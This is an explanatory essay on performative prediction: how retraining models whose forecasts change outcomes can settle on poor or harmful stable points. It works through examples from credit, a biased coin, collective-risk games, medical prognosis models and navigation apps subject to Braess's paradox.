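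But if the unresponsive part drifts, the stable point moves and retraining has to follow it. Suppose road A loses one minute of its advantage every week because of growing roadworks. With k = 0.01 and weekly retraining, the app's prediction stays about half a minute behind the stable point. Old data do harm in this case, because an app that averaged its whole history would fall further behind each week. The developer therefore has to weigh keeping predictions steady against keeping up with the drift.

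Memory can make retraining less stable. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of their examples, the next outcome is

1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (prediction).

Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so a change in that outcome affects the next one twice, through the prediction and through the world's memory. Retraining therefore settles only if ε is below 1/2, whereas without memory it would settle for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.6, the predictions would settle at 2.5 without memory, but with memory they grow without bound. Keeping each model in use until the data settle doesn't prevent this, because the memory builds up each model's effect over time.

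Brown and colleagues also considered groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, as loan applicants might. They found that waiting for the slowest group before retraining takes about as many rounds as retraining every round, but needs fewer retrainings. Slow reactions can even help. If half the drivers in the two-road example follow this week's prediction and half still follow last week's, the swings partly cancel and the limit on k doubles to 0.05.

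Drivers may also use several competing apps, each retrained on traffic that the others have influenced. Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that such retraining converges if the squares of all the developers' factors εβ/γ add up to less than 1, as Farina and Perdomo recount in their paper on online algorithms. With four similar apps, this requires each factor to be below 0.5, and with 100, below 0.1. Farina and Perdomo showed that mixtures remove this condition too. If every developer uses a no-regret method, the joint record of their models approaches a stable mixture, in which no developer could do better by switching to one fixed model.

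### What a developer can check

A developer chooses the loss, so they can usually work out β and γ. The sensitivity, ε, is much harder to check. Comparing two models in use can show that ε is too large, but it can't show that ε is small enough for all other models. If people are known to apply a cutoff when they use the predictions, that is already a reason to doubt the condition.

Published experiments offer little help in estimating ε for a real system. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models. All the credit simulations described above use reactions that the researchers made up.

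A developer can more easily check whether retraining is settling. In the two-road example with k = 0.01, the prediction changes by 10, −4, 1.6 and −0.64 minutes in successive rounds. Each change is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so the shrinking factor is 0.4. The alternating signs show that the predictions are self-defeating. A real model has many parameters and noisy data, so such ratios are only a guide, but a developer should worry if the changes between successive models stop shrinking. Persistent changes may also come from outside drift, which comparison with a group unaffected by the model can help to reveal.

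These checks require waiting long enough for people to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic adjusts to new route advice within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring model. If applicants take two years to adapt, 16 rounds of retraining would take 32 years.

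## Why a stable model can still predict badly or do harm

Once retraining no longer changes the model, the developer has no reason, based on the data, to replace it. But a model the developer never tried might have a much lower performative risk. The stable model might also predict very well while the people who act on its predictions fare badly.

### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between a stable point and a performative optimum with a biased coin. A forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts that the chance of heads is

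0.5 + θX.

The true chance of heads is

0.5 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is how much the feature really reveals about the coin, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. If both are 0.2 and X is 1, the prediction is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ.

At a stable point, the predicted probability of heads equals the actual probability, so 0.5 + θ = 0.7 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. Both probabilities are then 75%. In general, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε).

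This forecast seems impossible to improve, but another one has a lower loss. If q is the true chance of heads, the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (prediction − q)².

The first part comes from the coin's randomness, so even a forecaster who knew q exactly couldn't avoid it. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and falls to zero as the result becomes certain. The second part is the penalty for getting q wrong.

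| Model | Prediction | True chance | Randomness | Penalty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimum, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), exaggerates the chance of heads by almost 7 percentage points. The exaggeration pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes it easier to predict, and this gain is larger than the penalty for exaggerating. Researchers call this *steering*, which means lowering the loss by changing the outcomes instead of learning more about them.

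Retraining won't find the optimal prediction, 83.3%. That prediction has a loss of 0.1944 on flips collected while the forecaster predicts 75%, so it looks worse than the 75% already in use. If the forecaster used 83.3% anyway, the next retraining would lower the prediction to 76.7%, the one after that to 75.3%, and later ones would bring it still closer to 75%.

In this example, the developer should probably be glad of that. The optimum's loss is only about 2% lower than the stable model's. Unlike the stable model, the optimum is not calibrated, so anyone who took its 83.3% at face value, for instance to decide how much to bet, would be misled. A model with lower performative risk therefore does not always give readers a better forecast.

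### Retraining towards the worst model

The gap can be far larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. Its loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²,

and the outcome z is ε times θ. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

For example, an influential investor might place a bet of size θ on a share price, with θ positive for a rise and negative for a fall. The bet earns θ times the price movement z, minus a cost of θ²/2. Other people copy the investor, so the price moves by 0.75θ.

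After each round, the investor works out which bet would have earned the most given how the price moved. That bet always equals z, the price change. A bet of 1 moves the price by 0.75, so the next bet is 0.75. That moves the price by 0.56, so the next bet is 0.56, and the bets keep shrinking towards 0. A bet of 0 is a stable point because the price doesn't move, so there is nothing to gain from betting.

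But a bet of θ really earns 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ². This is highest at 1 and −1 and lowest at 0, so retraining moved the investor from one of the best bets to the worst.

Every step on the way looked like an improvement. The first bet of 1 earned 0.25. Given the same price movement, a bet of 0.75 would have earned 0.281, so the investor switched to it. The new bet earned only 0.141, because a smaller bet moves the price less. A developer who tested each new model on the latest data before releasing it would have approved every change.

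The convergence theorem applies here because ε is below γ/β = 1. The stable point is the best model when ε is below 0.5 and the worst when it is above, so for any value between 0.5 and 1, retraining is guaranteed to reach the worst model. The gap in earnings between the best bet and the stable one also has no limit. Raising the investor's maximum bet from 1 to 10 would increase that gap from 0.25 to 25.

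The example depends on an unusual loss. Half the squared error is

½(z − θ)² = −θz + θ²/2 + z²/2,

which is the investor's loss plus z²/2. Retraining treats the outcomes as fixed, so the extra term makes no difference to it, and θ would still go 1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on. Yet under squared error the model at 0 is the best one, because its prediction comes exactly true. The same path leads to the best model under one loss and to the worst under the other.

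Any part of a loss that depends only on what happens to people doesn't affect ordinary retraining, because that part is the same for every model being compared. Adding a term for patients' survival or drivers' travel times would therefore change nothing as long as the developer kept retraining in this way.

### How far apart stable points and optima can be

If people react weakly enough, a stable point can't be far from an optimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, when the loss is strongly convex, the distance between them is at most

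2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A short argument shows where this comes from. Let d be the distance between the two models.

1. On the data that the stable model produces, the stable model has the lowest loss. By strong convexity, the optimum's loss on the same data is higher by at least (γ/2)d².
2. Putting the optimum into use shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd.
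3. The optimum ends up with a loss no higher than the stable model's, so the saving in step 2 must cover the extra loss in step 1. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin, γ is 2 and L is 1, so the optimal prediction can differ from the stable one by at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The actual difference is 8.3 points. If the coin followed the forecast a tenth as strongly, the bound would fall to 2 points.

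For the investor, L and γ are both 1, and the bound is 1.5. But every permitted bet is within 1 of the stable point at 0, so the bound excludes nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that in their example the bound stops excluding anything just as ε passes 0.5, where the stable point changes from the best model to the worst.

The bound also limits the distance between parameters, but developers care more about the difference in loss. Perdomo and colleagues bound that difference too, but they must also assume a limit on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Both bounds depend on ε, which developers rarely know.

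A developer who wants the optimum has to learn how people react instead of just fitting the latest data. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, then calculating which model would do best on the data it would itself produce. With the coin, the forecaster could try predictions of 60% and 80% and observe heads 72% and 76% of the time. Raising the prediction by 20 points raises the chance of heads by 4 points, so ε is 0.2. It follows that μ is also 0.2 and the optimal prediction is 83.3%.

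This works because the coin's response follows a straight line. Miller and colleagues prove that when a model shifts the data in proportion to its parameters, their method needs much less data than trial and error. For a wider class of reactions, they show that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β), so a developer can find the optimum by gradual adjustment. Above that value it may not be bowl-shaped, and small adjustments can lead to a poor model.

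### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

Many developers check calibration instead of searching for an optimum. This looks like a safe goal because Perdomo showed that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. The result also covers *multicalibration*, a stronger condition that requires predictions to be right on average within each of many groups, such as applicants under 30 or applicants with two credit cards, as well as overall.

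One algorithm that achieves this, called K29, works as follows:

1. For each new person, go through the possible predictions between 0 and 1. For each one, add up the errors in past cases, giving more weight to similar people who received a similar prediction.
2. Publish a prediction for which this sum is zero, so that past cases like it were too high as much as too low. If the sum is never zero, publish 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the errors.
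3. After many rounds, stop learning. For each later person, pick one of the past rounds at random and use the model from that round.

The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as much data. The same is true of ordinary prediction, where predictions don't affect outcomes.

Perdomo also proved that predictions of this kind are stable for squared error, at least when the outcome is yes or no and the groups are chosen suitably. They therefore have the weakness of other stable models, and Perdomo shows how bad this can get. Suppose that after a prediction of p, the outcome happens with probability

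- p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and
- p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

As in the earlier election with a jump at 50%, no single prediction comes true. But a forecaster who chooses randomly between 50% and 50.1% is right on average, because the two errors of one percentage point cancel. The forecaster will therefore pass any calibration test too coarse to tell 50% from 50.1%.

These forecasts are useless for telling what will happen. They explain none of the variance in the outcomes, and their average squared error is 0.25, the same as for giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If the forecaster predicted 0% instead, the outcome would happen only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01. A prediction of 100% would have the same error, because the outcome would then happen 99% of the time.

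The forecaster's choice has made the world as unpredictable as it could be. Calibration can't reveal this because it compares predictions only with the outcomes that followed them, not with the outcomes that other predictions would have caused.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Suppose the outcome in Perdomo's example is whether a student graduates. Predicting 0% and predicting 100% are then equally accurate, but almost no students graduate under the first prediction and almost all do under the second. A developer who minimized the performative risk would have no reason to prefer the second.

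The performative optimum can even be a model that leads to the bad outcome. In the earlier example, the school gives decisive help to every student with a predicted chance of graduating below 50%. If the model predicts 49.9%, the student gets help and graduates, and the squared error is 0.251. If it predicts exactly 50%, the student gets no help and drops out, and the squared error is 0.25. Every other prediction has a higher loss, so the performative optimum is to predict 50%, which leads the student to drop out.

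*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem among people whose results depend on each other. It uses a game called the collective-risk dilemma, which represents problems such as containing a pandemic or preventing dangerous climate change. Each player starts with some money and chooses whether to pay towards preventing a disaster. If enough players pay, everyone is safe; otherwise, each player loses everything with some probability.

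Ten people have €100 each, and each can pay €20 to help protect the group. If fewer than five pay, each person has a 40% risk of losing everything. Before each round, a forecaster publishes a prediction of who will pay, and everyone believes it. A person gains from paying only if exactly four others will pay. With fewer, the €20 is wasted, and with more, the group is safe anyway.

If the forecast is that nobody will pay, each person sees that their own payment couldn't prevent the disaster, so nobody pays. The forecast is completely accurate, and each person is left with €60 on average. If the forecast instead names five people who will pay, those five pay because they see that the group needs each of their payments, and the other five don't because they see that theirs aren't needed. This forecast is also completely accurate, but it leaves the group with an average of €90 per person.

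Retraining rarely finds the better forecast. The forecaster simply predicts that everyone will do what they did last time, which leads to one of three results:

- If the forecast names exactly five payers, it comes true and stays.
- If it names four, those four see only three others paying and give up. The other six each believe that they are the missing fifth payer, so all six pay. The next forecast names six payers, nobody feels needed, and nobody pays.
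- If it names any other number, nobody sees exactly four others paying, so nobody pays.

Only one of the 11 possible starting numbers, from 0 to 10, leads to success. If they are all equally likely, the forecaster ends up with the bad forecast 10 times out of 11. With 1,000 people and a threshold of 500, it would be 1,000 times out of 1,001. Góis and colleagues prove a general version for N people, in which retraining reaches "nobody pays" within two steps with probability at least 1 − O(1/N), so the chance of not getting there in two steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by N.

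The paper describes this as retraining that minimizes welfare. Strictly speaking, welfare would be slightly lower if four people paid in vain than if nobody paid, but the paper treats the wasted payments as negligible compared with the loss from the disaster.

The theorem assumes that everyone trusts the forecast fully, that all the players belong to one group, and that the first forecast is random. Real people are also less exact, and some would pay out of duty or caution. A forecaster who understood the game could start with a forecast of five rather than a random one. The theorem is best read as a warning about what retraining does when nobody steers it towards a good result.

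Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In simulations on networks where a few people have many connections, groups still spent most of their time below the threshold, and that share rose as the network grew. The forecasts often cycled there instead of settling. Góis and colleagues also simulated people who trust a forecaster more after accurate forecasts and less after wrong ones. A neural network trained for accuracy on a network of 20 such people still produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. Trust doesn't protect people here because the forecast that nobody will cooperate keeps coming true, which makes them trust the forecaster more.

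Sometimes the only forecast that can come true is of a bad outcome. For example, three people stand in a row, each in a group with their immediate neighbours, and two thirds of each group must pay for it to be safe. The people at the ends are in groups of two, where both members must pay, so all three groups are safe only if everyone pays. But the middle person's group of three needs only two payers, so that person will stop paying if both neighbours are expected to pay. A forecast that everyone pays therefore can't come true, and the only one that can is that nobody pays. Here a forecaster has to give up either accuracy or welfare, and Góis and colleagues also trained a forecaster to aim for welfare.

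### Medical models that look better after doing harm

Doctors often use a predicted outcome to decide who gets a treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines when this harms patients without making the model look worse.

Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to patients likely to live longest. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients it was helping.

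To see how the model's score can change, suppose that half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the fast group survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
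| Survivors with fast tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the usual measure of a medical model's *discrimination*, or how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of surviving than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

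Before the change, 60% of survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones. Across all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the model ranked 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% correctly. In another 48%, both patients had the same type of tumour. Each of these pairs counts as half, so the AUC was 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, 75% of survivors had slow tumours and two thirds of those who died had fast ones. The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, which is higher because a hundred more patients died.

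van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that it now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cutoff, and that a single yes-or-no feature separates the patients into two groups.

| Outcome that the model predicts | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
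|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The pattern in the table arises because only one group's treatment changes. AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together. In the radiotherapy example, nothing changed for patients with slow tumours, so the outcomes could only move apart if patients with fast tumours did worse.

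The last row describes a common situation in which a good model appears to be failing. Suppose half the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, half have a 10% risk, and none have been getting preventive drugs. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat them, and their risk falls to 15%. The share of all patients who have heart attacks falls from 20% to 12.5%. But the two groups' risks are now much closer, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

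These results hold however accurate the model was before anyone used it. If a treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with good prospects, the AUC can't fall. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, using the model could do harm while its AUC stayed stable or rose, even when treatment effects weren't extreme, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

#### What calibration can detect

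Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, at least at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated once doctors use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

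That conclusion goes a little too far, because the theorem shows only that the model didn't change the outcome it predicts. The hospital introduced the model to spare patients the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them. If radiotherapy did nothing for fast tumours, survival would stay at 40%, the model would stay calibrated, and those patients would be better off without the side effects.

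A developer can't tell harm from benefit by lost calibration alone either. The heart attack model loses its calibration too, because the 30% risk it predicts has fallen to 15%. The developer also has to know whether the predictions are too high or too low, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

Retraining then removes even this warning. A model retrained on the new radiotherapy data would predict 60% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones. It would be calibrated, and its AUC of 0.71 would mean better discrimination than before. As long as the hospital's cutoff lay between these two predictions, the same patients would go without treatment and the next retraining would change nothing. The model would be stable, but there would be 100 more deaths among every 1,000 patients.

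*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients never get ECMO and die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for them. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because no such patient would have received ECMO.

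### What is known from real deployments

All the failures described so far come from theorems, simulations and invented cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and the players in Góis and colleagues' game are computer programs.

Balcarcel and colleagues report that few prediction models are in use in intensive care and that there is little evidence that they improve patients' outcomes. The lack of documented harm is therefore only weakly reassuring, because there have been few chances to observe any.

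The conditions for harm exist in practice. Doctors have scoring systems for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, that are meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. This is the same kind of rule as in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite it as an example of the practice, not as proof of harm. Harm would depend on how much the untreated patients would have gained from treatment.

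Low scores in real use are just as hard to interpret. When other researchers tested a widely used commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it performed poorly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say a result like this may mean that a model doesn't work well in new hospitals, or that doctors acted on its warnings and prevented some of the cases it predicted.

The clearest real example in this literature suggests a benefit. Farina and Perdomo describe a jump in graduation at the cutoff in Wisconsin's schools, which favours the students below it, who get the extra help. If the help caused the jump, the schools made the warnings wrong by acting on them, as they intended.

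Some effects on patients wouldn't appear in outcome records. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, a patient who would have died within days on life support may die today because doctors read a hopeless prognosis and switched off the machines. Either way, the record shows a death and the prediction counts as correct. Mertens argues that such cases matter morally too.

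Regulators' plans would miss much of this harm. The American and European medicines agencies both recommend monitoring AI models after they come into use, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the guidance concentrates on predictive performance. The researchers recommend trials that give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare how their patients fare with how other doctors' patients do.

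## How accurate route advice can slow everyone down

Road traffic is a simpler case than medicine. Nearly all drivers want a shorter trip, and a small model is enough to calculate how many minutes an accurate prediction can add to their trips.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

In a *user equilibrium*, no driver can save time by changing route alone. All the routes in use between two places then take the same time, and any unused route would take at least as long. In a *system optimum*, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, trace both ideas to the traffic researcher John Wardrop, who described them in 1952.

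The two patterns can differ because drivers choose routes by their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause others. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, add that real city traffic is probably closer to the user equilibrium. A navigation app that shows each user the fastest route moves traffic even closer to that equilibrium, because drivers learn of faster routes they had missed.

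### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer, even if the number of drivers stays the same. In a standard example, 4,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow bridge, which takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars using it, and a wide highway, which takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The bridge comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

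The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some could save time by switching. Each bridge carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes to cross, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then a shortcut opens from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, and it takes no time to drive. A driver who uses it crosses both bridges and avoids both highways. The first driver to try it needs only 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 use it, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody gains by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes, 45 on the highway and 40 on the bridge.

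An app that predicts 80 minutes for the shortcut and 85 for either old route is exactly right. Retraining it on the drivers' travel times would change nothing, and no model could have a lower prediction error, so it is both a stable point and a performative optimum. But if drivers knew only the roads on their app, an app that left out the shortcut could predict 65 minutes and be just as accurate, and everyone would arrive 15 minutes sooner.

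Braess's original example has six cars and slightly different roads. There, the new road raises the travel time from 83 to 92.

### When only some drivers have the app

The shortcut does less damage when few people know about it. Suppose that n drivers have an app that shows it, and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each bridge then carries all n app users and half of the other drivers, which makes 2,000 + n/2 cars. The travel times in minutes are

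- 40 + n/100 for app users, who cross two bridges, and
- 65 + n/200 for everyone else.

| Drivers with the app | Their time | Other drivers' time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 500 users, the app shortens the average trip by about 19 seconds, but with more than 1,000 it makes the average trip longer. Drivers without the app have longer trips at every level of adoption, because app users who would otherwise take a highway are crowding their bridge.

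The best number of app users is 500 because each new user delays other drivers. A driver who gets the app swaps a highway for a second bridge, which saves the driver 25 − n/200 minutes. But the extra car slows everyone on that bridge by a hundredth of a minute, for a total of 20 + n/200 minutes. The net saving is 5 − n/100 minutes, which falls to zero at n = 500.

Each driver still has a good reason to get the app. Its users are always at least five minutes faster than other drivers, so comparing the two groups would make the app look good even when it slows everyone down.

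High adoption can also cause delays where Braess's paradox is impossible. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two separate routes that can each admit only a limited number of cars an hour, and fewer once they are congested. If many drivers have the app and nearly all of them follow it, more cars may head for one route than can enter it, even though the two routes together have room for everyone. A queue then builds up at the entrance, but it doesn't change the modelled app's advice, because the app compares only the travel times on the routes themselves.

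### How large the loss can be

With all 4,000 drivers on the shortcut, the average trip takes about 1.24 times the system optimum of 64.7 minutes. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that this ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic. The limit can't be any lower, because the bridge example reaches it with 4,500 cars. With that many cars, the shortcut raises everyone's time from 67.5 minutes, which is also the system optimum, to 90.

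Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, give a short proof that also covers drivers who know different roads:

1. At the user equilibrium, every driver is already on the fastest route they know. If travel times on the roads stayed as they are, moving drivers to their routes at the system optimum couldn't reduce the total.
2. Any saving must therefore come from roads becoming less crowded. Take a road that needs a·x + b minutes with x cars on it, and suppose it has f cars at the equilibrium and g at the optimum. The g cars save a·g·(f − g) minutes between them. This is largest when g is half of f, and even then it is at most a quarter of the time that all drivers spend on that road at the equilibrium.
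3. Adding up all the roads, the optimum saves at most a quarter of the total time. The equilibrium therefore takes at most 4/3 as long as the optimum.

Real delays often rise more steeply than this. Traffic engineers use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads that includes the fourth power of the traffic. Suppose a long road always takes 60 minutes and a short one takes 60·s⁴ minutes, where s is the share of drivers on it. At the user equilibrium, everyone takes the short road and the trip takes 60 minutes. If a third of the drivers took the long road instead, the short one would take 12 minutes and the average trip would take 28.

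Roughgarden and Tardos show that when delays rise steeply enough with traffic, there is no limit to the ratio between drivers' total travel time when they choose their own routes and the total under the best possible routing. They do prove a weaker guarantee: drivers who choose for themselves never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the best possible routing. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* attributes 15–30% of the minutes lost to congestion in five cities to selfish route choices.

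### Charging or routing by the delay each driver causes

Drivers would reach the system optimum by themselves if they took account of the delay they cause. On a bridge with x cars, one more car costs the others x/100 minutes in total, which is the same as its own crossing time. A bridge should therefore count double. In general, if a road takes ℓ(x) minutes with x cars on it, drivers should treat it as taking

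ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x)

minutes, where ℓ′(x) is the time that one more car adds to each trip. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older result that the user equilibrium for these adjusted times is the system optimum for the real ones, provided that x·ℓ(x) is a convex function, meaning that its slope never falls as traffic grows.

In the example, the optimum has 500 drivers on the shortcut and 1,750 on each old route. Each bridge carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes to cross. If each bridge's crossing time is counted twice, the shortcut comes to 4 × 22.5 = 90 minutes and an old route to 2 × 22.5 + 45 = 90, so nobody has a reason to switch.

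A toll on each bridge worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time would have the same effect. But each driver's travel time and tolls would then add up to the equivalent of 90 minutes, which is worse for them than 80 minutes in traffic unless they get the money back somehow.

An app could instead route people by the adjusted times without charging anyone. It would send 3,500 drivers on a 67.5-minute trip and 500 on a 45-minute one. Any one of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by ignoring the advice or switching to a competing app that shows the fastest route. Taking turns would be fairer, since each driver would get the shortcut one day in eight and average 64.7 minutes, but drivers would still be tempted to take it on the other seven days.

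Nearly all of the gain comes from keeping most drivers off the shortcut, and closing it would bring the average back to 65 minutes. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, found that in some cases a new road reduces total travel time as long as drivers pay for the delay they cause, while in others it doesn't reduce total travel time even then.

*A general framework for nonlocal traffic flow models on networks* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a Braess network, two kinds of optimized routing cut total travel time by 14% and 19% compared with routing drivers by current travel times. Some of this gain probably comes from better timing. Current travel times don't show a queue until it starts to form, and by then many more drivers are on their way to it.

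### When more information hurts the people who get it

When some drivers learn about more roads and everyone else's knowledge stays the same, the drivers who learned more can end up with slower trips. Acemoglu and colleagues, who studied when this happens, call it the *informational Braess paradox*. In the bridge example, it happens if more than 2,500 drivers get the app, because their trips then take longer than the 65 minutes they took without it.

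It can also occur on networks where opening a new road to everyone never does harm. One of their examples, rescaled here to a commute, has a direct highway that everyone knows and a way through a town, with two roads into the town and two out of it. With x thousand cars, the travel times in minutes are

- 10x on the highway,
- 7.5 + 10x on the old road into town and 5x on the new one, and
- 13.3x on the valley road out of town and always 20 on the ring road.

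One group of 3,250 drivers knows the old road and the valley road, and another group of 1,000 knows the new road and the ring road. At the user equilibrium, 2,500 of the larger group take the highway, everyone else goes through the town, and every trip takes 25 minutes.

Then the larger group learns about the new road. Its drivers stop using the old road, and some also leave the highway, so 1,500 of them now take the new road. This makes the trip through town slower for the other 1,000 drivers, who move to the highway. The trip now takes everyone 27.5 minutes, including the larger group.

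Acemoglu and colleagues show that the informational paradox is impossible if a network consists of one or more *linearly independent* networks joined end to end. In a linearly independent network, every route includes at least one stretch of road that no other route uses. On any network not built this way, some combination of delays and drivers' knowledge produces the paradox. The town example is not built this way because each road into town leads to both roads out, so every stretch of a route through the town is also part of another route.

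The ordinary paradox is possible on fewer networks, those where two routes can use the same road in opposite directions. The shortcut between the bridges would be such a road if it were open both ways.

Few real road networks pass the stricter test, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider the informational paradox hard to rule out. But they prove only that, for each network that fails the test, some combination of delays would cause the paradox. They leave open how likely such delays are and whether anyone can detect the paradox in a real city.

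They also show that one group can be slowed by more than the 4/3 limit, because that limit applies to all drivers together. Suppose some people know only a short road whose travel time grows in proportion to its traffic, while many others also know a long road that always takes 60 minutes. The better-informed drivers keep joining the short road until it takes 60 minutes too. At the system optimum, the short road would take 30 minutes, so people who know only that road spend twice as long on it as they would at the optimum.

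### How much traffic, and what kind of network

Pas and Principio showed that Braess's paradox occurs only within an intermediate range of demand, which in the bridge example is between 3,000 and 9,000 cars. With 2,000 cars, the shortcut cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. With more than 9,000 cars, each bridge takes longer than a highway even without the shortcut, so nobody wants to cross a second one.

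This range is wide, and traffic can enter it just as the morning rush builds. A road that helps at night may do harm when most people are travelling. An app could respond by showing the shortcut only at quiet times.

Some people may also give up their trips when traffic gets slower. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, recalculated Braess's original network on this assumption. In the main case, the new road raised the travel time per trip from 70 to 80 units and reduced the number of trips by 9%. The paradox therefore still occurs, and the people who give up their trips are also worse off.

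Whether Braess' paradox can occur also depends on the layout of the roads. In *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, Lu and Miller (2026) studied street grids where all roads are alike and everyone drives from one corner to the opposite one. In the grids they examined, which had up to 100 blocks on a side, at most about 4% of possible new links could ever cause the paradox. On square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks, none could. But they also cite proofs that the paradox is very likely in large random networks, and real cities match neither model exactly.

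Traffic reportedly improved when a road closed in Stuttgart and when New York's 42nd Street closed. Nagurney and Nagurney mention both as possible cases of the paradox in reverse, but point out that it is hard to control demand or measure travel times on real roads. Traffic may have improved because fewer people drove.

### What drivers would do without an app

Commuters who make the same trip every day might find the shortcut on their own, and the app would then make no difference. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) reviews laboratory experiments in which volunteers repeatedly chose routes, usually for money. Using only travel times from earlier rounds, the groups reached the user equilibrium on average. In one experiment on Braess's network, the new road slowed the volunteers down, as the theory predicts.

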